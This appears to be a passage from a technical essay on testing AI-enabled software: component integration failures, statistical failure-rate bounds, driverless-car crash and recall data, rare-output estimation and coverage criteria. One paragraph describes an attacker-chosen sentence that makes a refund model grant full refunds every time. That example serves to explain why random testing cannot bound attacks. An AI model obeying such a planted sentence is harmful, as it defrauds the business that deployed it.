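If the software assigned one of four labels ten times a second, 5.6 seconds would allow 4^56 sequences, or about 5 × 10^33, which is far too many to test. But the software discarded the history whenever the label changed, whichever labels were involved. A tester could have replaced the perception system with a stub, moved a simulated object steadily across the road while its label alternated, and checked whether the software predicted that the object would enter the car's path.

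A constant label might not have saved her. When the label stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software predicted that she would move along the next lane instead of across it. A longer history under one label might have corrected this prediction, but no label lasted much more than a second.

The software was only part of the cause. NTSB investigators found that the operator had been watching a television show on her phone and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force if she had been paying attention. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and switched off Volvo's emergency braking. The car's automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a monitor that checked only for such failures would not have detected a problem.

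After the crash, Uber changed the path prediction to use the tracking history. The company told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). That is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but weaker evidence that the software would handle situations its engineers had not yet seen.

### Why tests of the parts do not add up

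Shao and colleagues use the term integration failure for cases where each component meets its own specification but the components fail together. They count a failure only if programmers could reduce it by changing how the components interact, without retraining the model. The $60 refund on a $40 kettle is an integration failure. The Tempe crash only partly fits the definition, because many of the labels were also wrong.

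Improving one component can also cause these failures. Suppose the refund model tends to suggest amounts that are $10 too low, so a programmer adds a line that raises every partial refund by $10. If a later version of the model suggests the right amounts, the shop will overpay each partial refund by $10. When other components come to depend on such a fix, the result is called a correction cascade. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini, 2025), a review of 124 papers, notes that correction cascades can leave a team stuck, because improving any single component makes the whole system less accurate. Uber's one-second delay was also a correction for another component's errors, and it slowed the car's response when the alarm was real.

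The review also repeats a principle that D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described in 2015, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns from all its inputs together, so changing one can alter how much weight it gives the others. Other programs may also rely on the model's output without the model's developers knowing. If the shop's stock system orders new kettles according to how often the model chooses "replacement", a new version that chooses a refund instead more often will also change the orders.

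The principle is an exaggeration for a program whose parts are well separated, but it is a fair warning about retraining a model. When a programmer edits one function, other programmers can trace which code calls it and rerun the tests that depend on it. Retraining can change any of a model's weights, so any email might get a new label. Suppose the old model gets 300 of 10,000 test emails wrong and the new one gets 200 wrong, with only 100 emails in both sets of errors. Accuracy has risen from 97 to 98 per cent, but the new model fails on 100 emails that the old one handled correctly.

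After a model update, the results of the 2,505 stub tests still hold if the host program and the list of permitted answers stay the same, because those tests never used the model. The team must repeat the tests that link emails to labels. A company that calls a model over the internet may have to repeat them whenever the provider changes the model, which is another reason to keep the two kinds of test apart.

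### When the same request gets a different reply

A test result is less useful if the same input might produce a different output tomorrow. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines repeatability as a component giving equivalent results for equivalent inputs. Language models lack it mainly because of random sampling, but turning sampling off does not always restore it.

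The remaining variation comes from rounding. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in that order gives 1. Adding 100,000,000 and 1 first gives 100,000,000 after rounding, so adding −100,000,000 then gives 0. A server that runs a language model usually handles requests from several users together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. The model can therefore give tokens slightly different scores for the same email at busy and quiet times. If two tokens have almost the same score, this difference can change which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

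Engineers often deal with rounding differences by accepting any result close enough to the expected one. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, cite earlier research in which up to 25 per cent of the automatic checks in deep-learning libraries allowed for such differences. Accepting close results works well for a number that should be 0.731 and comes out as 0.7311, but not for a label, because the host program has to run either the code for a partial refund or the code for a replacement.

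Testers can send the same email several times, but they can easily miss rare answers. If the model chooses "partial refund" 95 per cent of the time and "replacement" 5 per cent, ten independent tries will all return "partial refund" about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). Storing the model's reply and replaying it makes a test of the host program repeatable, but the test then covers only that reply.

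### Errors over many steps

An agent is a program that lets a language model call one tool after another until it finishes a task. If an agent has ten tools and makes 50 calls, there are 10^50 possible sequences of calls, not counting the different values it could pass to each tool.

Suppose an agent performs a 50-step task that a single wrong step would ruin. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and errors at different steps are independent, the agent's chance of success is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. To succeed on 95 per cent of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.9 per cent of its steps right.

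Without the independence assumption, an average error rate of 1 per cent per step is compatible with any success rate from 50 to 99 per cent on a 50-step task. If the errors all fall in the same 1 per cent of tasks, perhaps because those tasks contain a document that the model cannot read, the agent completes the other 99 per cent without error. If no task contains more than one error, half of all tasks fail, since 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

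Agents can also recover from mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs four in five of its errors before they do harm, the effective error rate falls to 0.2 per cent per step, and the chance of success rises to 0.998^50, or about 0.90. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely because it becomes part of the next prompt. Shao and colleagues found that after three or four rounds of conversation, an agent called Godmode-GPT began to repeat commands that had already failed. A team has to run whole tasks to learn which effect dominates, because tests of single steps don't show how one step affects the next.

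### What studies of real projects have found

Openja and colleagues read the test code of 11 open-source machine-learning projects and sorted the tests by hand. The tests covered 17 properties, such as correctness, consistency and efficiency, but the projects frequently tested only about 20 to 30 per cent of them. Security and privacy tests made up 2 per cent of the tests in computer-vision projects and 0.5 per cent in language projects. The sample is small and predates the widespread use of agents, so it is better evidence of early testing than of current practice.

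In August and September 2025, Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or should test. About 19 per cent of the 128 answers concerned accuracy and similar measures, while no other property exceeded about 6 per cent. This does not prove the researchers' claim that accuracy dominates testing, because four in five answers named something else and the question did not separate what practitioners test from what they should test.

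Before their survey, the researchers tried to list the qualities that matter in a machine-learning component. They collected 163 qualities from standards and earlier studies, merged them into 80 groups and judged where a team could test each group. They found that 10 groups can be tested only in the whole system, including whether the software can share a computer with other programs without slowing them down. They thought a team could test 44 of the remaining groups on the component alone, but not the other 26.

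For applications that call language models, the largest body of evidence here comes from Shao and colleagues. They examined the May 2024 code of 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents. They read more than 3,000 issue reports, confirmed 320 user-reported defects and found others themselves, for a total of 546. They found more than three types of defect in 77 of the applications.

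In 26 of the 100 applications, the model's output did not always fit the format the rest of the code required. For example, the finance module of h2oGPT needed JSON, a standard format for structured data, but the model sometimes returned another format, which the code could not read. Even when the format was right, a value might be missing. A stub that returned badly formed text would have exposed the fault without calling the model.

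Other defects involved timing. One application processed a batch of documents on the assumption that the language model would be faster than the code that used its output. In a test with 20 files, the model took 0.82 seconds per file and the code took 0.66, so the code tried to read results that did not exist yet and crashed. Each part could have passed its own tests, since neither gave a wrong answer.

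Some failures are simple to fix. DB-GPT turns plain-language questions into database queries. When researchers gave it 1,534 questions, 24 per cent of the queries contained syntax errors, and the program showed the user an unhelpful message. Fixed rules, or a second attempt with the error message added to the prompt, would have repaired only about 27 per cent of the faulty queries, or roughly 100 of 370.

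The researchers started from reports of problems, so the study leaves out defects that developers caught before release. They also counted some missing safeguards as defects. For example, 83 applications didn't check the format of the input. Many of the models are now old, and the 85 applications that could exceed a model's limit on text length might do so less often with newer models. Better models are less likely to remove the mismatch between flexible text and strict code. *LIDL*, a 2026 paper on locating such defects, still lists mismatched output formats and wrong values in tool calls among the main types.

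Replacing a conventional controller with a trained model may also remove limits that engineers could see and test. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) compared 31 conventional controllers with 31 AI-enabled ones, all built in Simulink, a widely used engineering program. They found blocks that handle limits and other abrupt changes, such as one that keeps a command below a maximum, in 10 of the conventional controllers and 4 of the AI-enabled ones. They concluded that such limits largely disappear when engineers use AI.

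The sample does not support such a broad conclusion. Of the 31 AI-enabled controllers, 23 use the same template, which has none of these blocks. Four of the other eight have them, a higher share than among the conventional controllers. The template is still concerning because it repeats one design choice in 23 controllers. If the only limit on a command is a penalty during training, a tester has no separate block to check and must rely on tests or proofs of the trained network.

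The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) finds that existing assurance practices for human-written software apply to software with AI components. It also says that reviews of design and code may provide little evidence about whether a learned component is safe, because a reviewer cannot understand its behaviour by reading billions of parameters. Both can be true if engineers apply different practices to different parts of the system. A reviewer can read the code that builds the prompt, check which answers the host program accepts, and see how it handles contradictory ones. The team still has to run the model to learn how often it gives the right answer.

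## What a finite number of tests shows about failure rates

Suppose the shop picks 300 customer emails at random, runs the refund service on them, and finds that staff agree with every answer. The service may still be wrong about other emails, but the team can calculate how high its error rate would have to be for finding no errors in 300 emails to be surprising.

The calculation depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues define a neural network's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023). If the refund service mishandles only Welsh emails (0.2 per cent of the total) and English emails about gift cards (0.3 per cent), its failure probability is 0.5 per cent.

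### The 3/n bound

If the failure probability is p, a random email passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent random emails all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A service that failed on 1 per cent of emails would therefore pass the shop's test only about one time in 20.

Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability after n passes and no failures. The bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. If the true failure probability is above the bound, n tests will all pass less than 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that the service has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

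The table shows how many passes each claim needs, and how long staff would take to judge the answers at one minute each.

| Failure probability below | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence | Staff time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 499 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | About 50,000 hours |

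A single failure raises the bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 47,400 tests to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. The team can't discard the failed run and repeat the test until it passes, because a service with a 5 per cent chance of passing each time has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

The formula does not include the number of execution paths, so a program with 2^100 paths needs the same 29,956 passes as a program with ten, even though the tests leave almost all of the larger program's paths untried. If faults on the untried paths together affected more than 1 in 10,000 emails, at least one test would probably have failed. A set of paths that customers almost never use hardly affects the failure probability, however many paths it contains.

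### Can ordinary statistics describe software errors?

Symons and Horner deny that ordinary statistics can do this job. Their 2014 argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary statistics describes errors using random variables.
2. Random variables contain no conditions of the form "if x, then do y", but programs are full of them.
3. So nobody can be sure that ordinary statistics applies to the errors in a program.
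4. The only other way to learn how the errors are distributed is to test every path, which takes too long.

The second premise is wrong. A random variable is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome of a chance process, and the rule can contain any number of conditions. For example, if a game pays $10 for rolling a six and costs $1 otherwise, the winnings are a random variable with an average of about 83 cents per roll. A variable that is 1 if the refund service mishandles a randomly chosen email and 0 if it doesn't is also a random variable, however many branches the service has.

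Symons and Horner add that even if statistics did apply, the sample would have to be impossibly large. They give its size as K = a^D, where D is the number of paths and a depends on the confidence required. With a = 100, which they use for 90 per cent confidence, a program with one path needs 100 tests and a program with two needs 10,000. They also think someone would have to compare the sample's members with each other to check that it is random, which would take about 100^100,000,000 seconds for a program with 100 million paths.

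But their formula concerns whether a program's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in a space with one dimension for every path. A shop that wants to know how often its service fails doesn't need the shape of that distribution. Each test gives one result, pass or fail, so the shop's problem has one dimension. The shop also doesn't have to compare the emails with each other, because the sample is random if the shop used a random method to pick them.

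Failures can be a matter of chance even in a program that does the same thing every time it gets the same input, although other critics dispute this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli accept that software is simply correct or incorrect, but they place the randomness in the environment, which supplies an unpredictable series of inputs. The computer scientist John Rushby similarly argues that a bug always causes a failure in the right circumstances, but those circumstances arise by chance. Bultan's short Java program, which fails for only five integers, contains nothing random, yet whether it fails on a random input is a matter of chance.

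In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) add that even a deterministic program can be unpredictable in practice. A pseudo-random number generator always gives the same output for the same input, but its designers make that output too hard to predict without running the generator.

Engineers still disagree about whether to use these methods. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, by Daniels and Tudor, reports that many practitioners distrust them. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical estimates of software failure, while the aviation standard DO-178C does not. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a system whose behaviour depends on the date, so tests run this month are weak evidence of how it will behave next year. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels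 and Tudor* that leaving out future dates is a textbook sampling mistake and doesn't justify giving up sampling.

Symons and Horner are right about a narrower point in their 2019 paper, that running a program for a long time gives statistics about its observed behaviour but doesn't let us infer how errors are distributed in the code. The 3/n bound, for example, doesn't show where the faults are. A service with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 could still fail every time for one customer in 20,000, and those customers might all write in the same language. For the shop as a whole, though, the failure rate in use is often what matters.

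### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of flight. If failures occur at a constant rate, the 3/n bound also holds when n is hours instead of tests. Showing that a system meets this requirement with 95 per cent confidence therefore takes about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. With a thousand copies of the system running day and night, it would take 342 years.

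Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why a system might be required to fail no more than once in 10^9 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, so the requirement is reasonable even though nobody can test for it.

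Butler and Finelli get a longer time because they start from a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight, and calculate the average wait to see one failure. That wait is 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Systems that receive inputs infrequently can be tested much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing to the same requirement would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second, as a flight controller might, but only 16 days for one that receives an input each month. The refund service is closer to the second system. At 100 emails a day, 29,956 emails would take ten months to arrive, but a computer that needs one second per email could process them all in about eight hours. Staff would then need 499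 hours to judge the answers.

Finding and fixing faults also gets harder as a program improves, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

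Testing works well for more modest goals. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had to fail no more than 1 in 1,000 of the times it was needed, and other protection systems backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini report in their 2022 paper that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. For the airliner requirement, they quote aviation guidance that sets no numerical limit on software errors because no method could confirm one with enough confidence.

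### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with test results. Littlewood and Strigini start with an engineer who considers every failure rate equally likely. After t0 hours without a failure, this engineer should put the probability of surviving another t hours at t0/(t0 + t). By this formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 99 per cent chance of surviving ten more hours, but only a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 1,000.

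For an engineer with other beliefs, the probability is ((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a, where a and b describe the prior. Each hour of testing adds 1 to b, and each failure would add 1 to a. An engineer who starts with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 can conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. But these values mean the engineer already put the chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test raised it by only about 4 percentage points.

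A good record in earlier projects is often too short to justify such a strong prior. If a development method has worked in all n projects so far, and engineers began with no view about it, they should expect it to work next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 11/12, so there is about an 8 per cent chance that the next product falls short.

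Earlier evidence is more useful when the goal is modest. Suppose another shop has used the same refund service on 20,000 emails without an error. If both shops' customers write the same kinds of email, the team needs only 9,956 more passes to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the team counts only half of the other shop's emails because its products differ, it needs 19,956. Deciding how much to count is difficult because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

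A proof or a very simple design can give engineers reason to think that a program has no faults at all. Suppose they put the chance that it has none at 50 per cent, and believe that if it is faulty, it fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. After the program passes 3,000 tests, the probability that it has no faults rises to 95 per cent. But if a faulty version would fail on only 1 in a million inputs, the same tests raise the probability to only 50.07 per cent.

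This reasoning doesn't help much with AI components. Bensalem and colleagues point out that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that nobody could believe a model might be perfect. They also consider ultra-high reliability unlikely for such models, because engineers have no full specification to build them from.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI components

The 3/n bound is reliable only to the extent that the tests match real use. Suppose the refund service gets 5 per cent of gift-card emails wrong, and these make up 0.1 per cent of last year's emails. If it makes no other mistakes, its failure probability is 1 in 20,000. If gift cards account for 10 per cent of emails in January, the failure probability rises a hundredfold to 1 in 200, although neither the model nor the host program has changed. For an AI component, the profile is often a sample of past inputs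 because nobody can write down the probability of every possible email or photograph.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) compares random testing to drawing balls from an urn, and says the comparison works only if the tester selects from the same things in the same way each time. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) give two conditions: the result of one test must not depend on the results of others, and the failure probability must stay the same. They find both plausible for a reactor's shutdown system, which may go a year between emergencies.

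Tests of AI components are often not independent. Neighbouring frames of a video, for example, show nearly the same scene, so a network that recognises a cyclist in one frame will probably recognise the same cyclist in the next. An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, and counting each as an independent test would wrongly put the failure probability below about 1 in 36,000. If a team generates 10,000 test emails from 100 templates, and all the emails from a template pass or fail together, it has in effect only 100 independent tests. The bound is then about 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

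For an agent, each test should be a whole task that starts from a realistic state. Random sampling of the model's replies causes no extra difficulty, because the failure probability covers both the choice of email and the choice of reply, provided the team tests with the settings it will use in production.

Strictly speaking, the count of passed tests returns to zero whenever the team changes the model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small fix can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. The team may have good reason to think an update is an improvement, but that belief is a prior until they test the updated model.

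The bound also assumes that the test oracle catches every failure. If staff independently overlook 20 per cent of wrong refunds, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n. If they never notice one kind of mistake, such as refunding a customer who falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken, the tests cannot limit how often the service makes it, however many pass. Staff may also reject correct answers. If they reject 1 in 1,000, they will report about 30 false failures in 29,956 tests, and someone has to check each one.

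None of this applies when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a particular sentence makes the model grant a full refund every time, and ordinary customers write it once in 10 million emails. The team would almost certainly miss it in 30,000 random tests. But once someone posts the sentence online, everyone who copies it gets a refund. Random testing measures how often customers trigger a fault by accident, so it can't bound an attacker's success rate.

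### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

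Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost that first distance. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference is 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers.

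Serious injuries are rarer, so their rate is less certain. Over about 220 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected for human drivers, or 47 fewer. These figures imply 3 crashes instead of 50. If Waymo's true rate produced an average of 7.75 crashes over this distance, the chance of 3 or fewer would be only 5 per cent. The data therefore support a reduction of at least 84 per cent, if the human benchmark is right and crashes are independent.

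That is strong evidence that the cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Fatalities are harder to assess because, at the human rate Kalra and Paddock use, only about three would be expected in 270 million miles. The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance. The crash data come from the company, although Quartz reports that the research has passed peer review.

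A system with a low crash rate can still have serious faults in rare situations. In December 2025, after Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, the company recalled its software because the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases. In one, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. At least five cases happened after an update that the company had said would fix the problem.

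To test how the cars handle school buses, we have to count encounters with school buses instead of miles. Suppose a car encountered a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles. A hundred million miles would include only 1,000 such encounters, and even if the cars stopped every time, we could conclude only that the probability of failure per encounter is below about 1 in 330. Crash statistics can miss these failures altogether, since an illegal pass that hits nobody doesn't count as a crash.

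Further recalls followed in 2026:

- In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could slow down for a flooded road without stopping, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported. An empty car had entered a flooded section of road in April.
- In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 cases of cars driving into closed freeway construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).
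- In November, it issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a police officer directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways and that the company then stopped freeway driving across the United States.

*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes a fault in driverless taxis at junctions. A car correctly stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the signal but had not kept obeying it while the officer was out of sight. The failure depends on a sequence of events that few miles of ordinary driving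 contain.

The freeway recall also shows how long it takes to confirm a fix. Tiền Phong reports eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, or about one every 4.6 days. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where the cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Even three days without an entry would have been weak evidence that the restriction worked. Waymo would have needed about 14 days (3 × 4.6) without one, a run that had only a 5 per cent chance of happening at the old rate.

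The school-bus fix took even longer. The Straits Times reports that federal investigators are examining whether the 2025 update failed, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed it.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

In a simulation, engineers can make rare situations common and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on 1 trip in 100,000, and engineers make this happen in half of 10,000 simulated trips. Each crash in those 5,000 trips gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If 50 of those trips end in a crash, the estimated probability of this kind of crash is 50 × 0.00002/10,000, or 1 in 10 million per trip. Without importance sampling, engineers would need about 500 million simulated trips to see 50 such crashes.

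The result can look far more complete than it is. The other 5,000 trips, without a pedestrian, may all have ended safely, but 5,000 passes can only show that the failure probability on ordinary trips is below about 6 in 10,000. That limit is thousands of times higher than the estimate for the pedestrian. The method gives a precise estimate for dangers that the engineers thought to include and almost no information about the rest. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the engineers assumed, the pedestrian estimate is also half what it should be, and a simulated pedestrian may not move like a real one.

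In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around a driverless car to behave dangerously at safety-critical moments. They reported that this made evaluating the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Another shortcut for language models is to calculate a reply's probability from the token probabilities the model outputs, without waiting for the model to produce that reply. If an unwanted reply has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 given those before it, multiplying these gives a probability of 10^-10 for the whole reply. A tester would have to sample about 10 billion replies to see it once.

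In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the probability that a model would respond to each test query with a particular harmful behaviour. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemicals.

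The method assumes that the extreme values follow a regular pattern. Suppose the worst of 100 emails has a 10^-16 chance of producing a certain wrong reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^-8 chance. Jones and colleagues use a pattern in which each tenfold increase in the number of emails divides the exponent by the same factor, which here is 2. The forecast is then 10^-4 for the worst of 10,000 emails, 10^-2 for 100,000 and 10^-1 for a million. A team that had tested 1,000 emails and found none with more than a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the wrong reply would therefore expect a million emails to include one that produces it one time in ten.

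Small errors in the pattern cause large errors in the forecast. If the true factor beyond 1,000 emails is 1.5 instead of 2, the worst of a million emails has a probability of about 0.004, which is 23 times lower than the forecast. The forecast can also be too low, since a new kind of email may be far worse than anything in the sample. It applies only to customers who write like those in the sample, not to attackers who search for the worst email.

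Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared the two approaches on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, was more accurate than extrapolating from the scores inside the model, and both did better than ordinary random sampling. But Wu and Hilton could write down their input distributions exactly, which is necessary for calculating the weights in importance sampling. The refund service cannot do this because it has only a collection of old emails.

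## How to choose tests when most cases cannot be run

If one email in 10,000 concerns an order that arrived twice, a random sample of 300 emails has a 3 per cent chance of including one. A tester who thinks of the case can write such an email in a minute. Choosing tests deliberately can therefore find faults that random testing would miss, but each way of choosing relies on an assumption about which untested cases will behave like the tested ones. Most of these assumptions come from testing conventional code, and they often fail for an AI component.

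### Conditions in the code

Structural coverage assumes that inputs which exercise the same parts of the code tend to succeed or fail together. Branch coverage is a weak form of structural coverage when a branch depends on several conditions. Suppose the refund service sends a case to staff if the amount is over $100 or the customer has had a refund before. Two tests that vary only the amount can produce both outcomes without showing whether an earlier refund makes any difference.

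Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome by itself. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, show that three tests are enough for a decision of the form "A or B":

| Over $100 | Earlier refund | Sent to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

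The top and bottom rows differ only in the amount, so they show that the amount matters. The middle and bottom rows do the same for earlier refunds. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2^n. For 36 conditions, the minimum is 37 tests, while testing every combination takes about 69 billion, or 22 years at 100 tests per second.

The untested combination can still trigger a fault. If the programmer wrote "one or the other but not both", all three tests would pass, but a customer with an earlier refund who asks for $300 would never reach staff.

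The US Federal Aviation Administration requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of 20,256 logical expressions from five airborne systems. About 81 per cent had a single condition, and only two expressions had 36 or more. For an expression with a single condition, MC/DC requires no more than branch coverage does, so it can leave just as many paths untested.

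Programmers can also make MC/DC easier to satisfy by splitting a complicated decision into several simple ones. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2014) compared functionally equivalent versions of four avionics systems, with and without this splitting, and found that test suites written for the split versions were generally smaller and caught fewer faults.

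Aviation engineers are supposed to write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. Tests written from the code would miss any requirement the programmers forgot to implement. If no test runs a piece of code, a test may be missing, or the program may do something nobody asked for.

A team can apply all this to the refund service's host program, with a stub in place of the model. It doesn't help with the model itself, because a network's code has hardly any decisions and a single input can run almost all of it.

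### Units in the network

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a measure called neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that at least one test switches on. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images switched on 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the units. Their software then generated new images that raised coverage and made several networks disagree about the answer.

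Full neuron coverage is a weak criterion for choosing tests. A single input that switched on all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network would reach 100 per cent coverage while testing only one of up to 2^300 activation patterns. Marijan and Gotlieb note that testers can easily find a set of inputs that achieves full coverage of a network, even though the network still fails on trivial adversarial examples.

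Researchers responded with finer measures. One divides the range of values that each unit took during training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. With 300 units and 1,000 sections per unit, there are 300,000 sections to reach. Each input reaches at most one section per unit, so reaching them all takes at least 1,000 inputs. Another measure adapts MC/DC to check whether a change in one unit's sign can change the sign of a unit in the next layer. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network form six layers of 50, which gives 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 pairs of units to check. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six such measures.

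Higher coverage does not seem to make tests better. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues modified algorithms that alter inputs to cause errors so that they also increased neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks' predictions towards particular labels. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 networks and reached the conclusion in its title.

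A likely reason is that nobody has specified what each unit should do. The shop can say why an earlier refund should send a case to staff, so a test of that condition can fail. A test that switches on the 40th unit in the third layer shows only that the unit can be on, because nobody has said what it is for.

These experiments mostly concern image networks, and they don't rule out a better measure. But recent work still relies on the original comparison with code. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that testers are more likely to find a problem in conventional code when they cover more statements, and that coverage for networks should likewise depend on which units are active. Supporting this analogy would require evidence that covering more units exposes more errors, and the earlier experiments mostly suggest otherwise.

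### Combinations of a few settings

Interaction testing assumes that each failure depends on only a few settings. If a program fails whenever it runs with a particular browser and database, any test with that pair will reveal the fault, whatever the other settings are.

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have collected evidence for this assumption. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that single settings triggered 67 per cent of the failures in a NASA database system, combinations of up to two settings accounted for 93 per cent, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98 per cent. In the medical devices, browser and server they also studied, no failure required a combination of more than six settings. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page, nobody has since found a failure that does.

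A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any group of settings of a chosen size. For three on/off switches, four tests cover every combination of two switches. One test has all three off, and each of the others has a different pair on. For ten switches, 13 tests cover every combination of three, while testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024. So few tests are enough because each one sets all ten switches and so covers one combination for each of the 120 possible groups of three.

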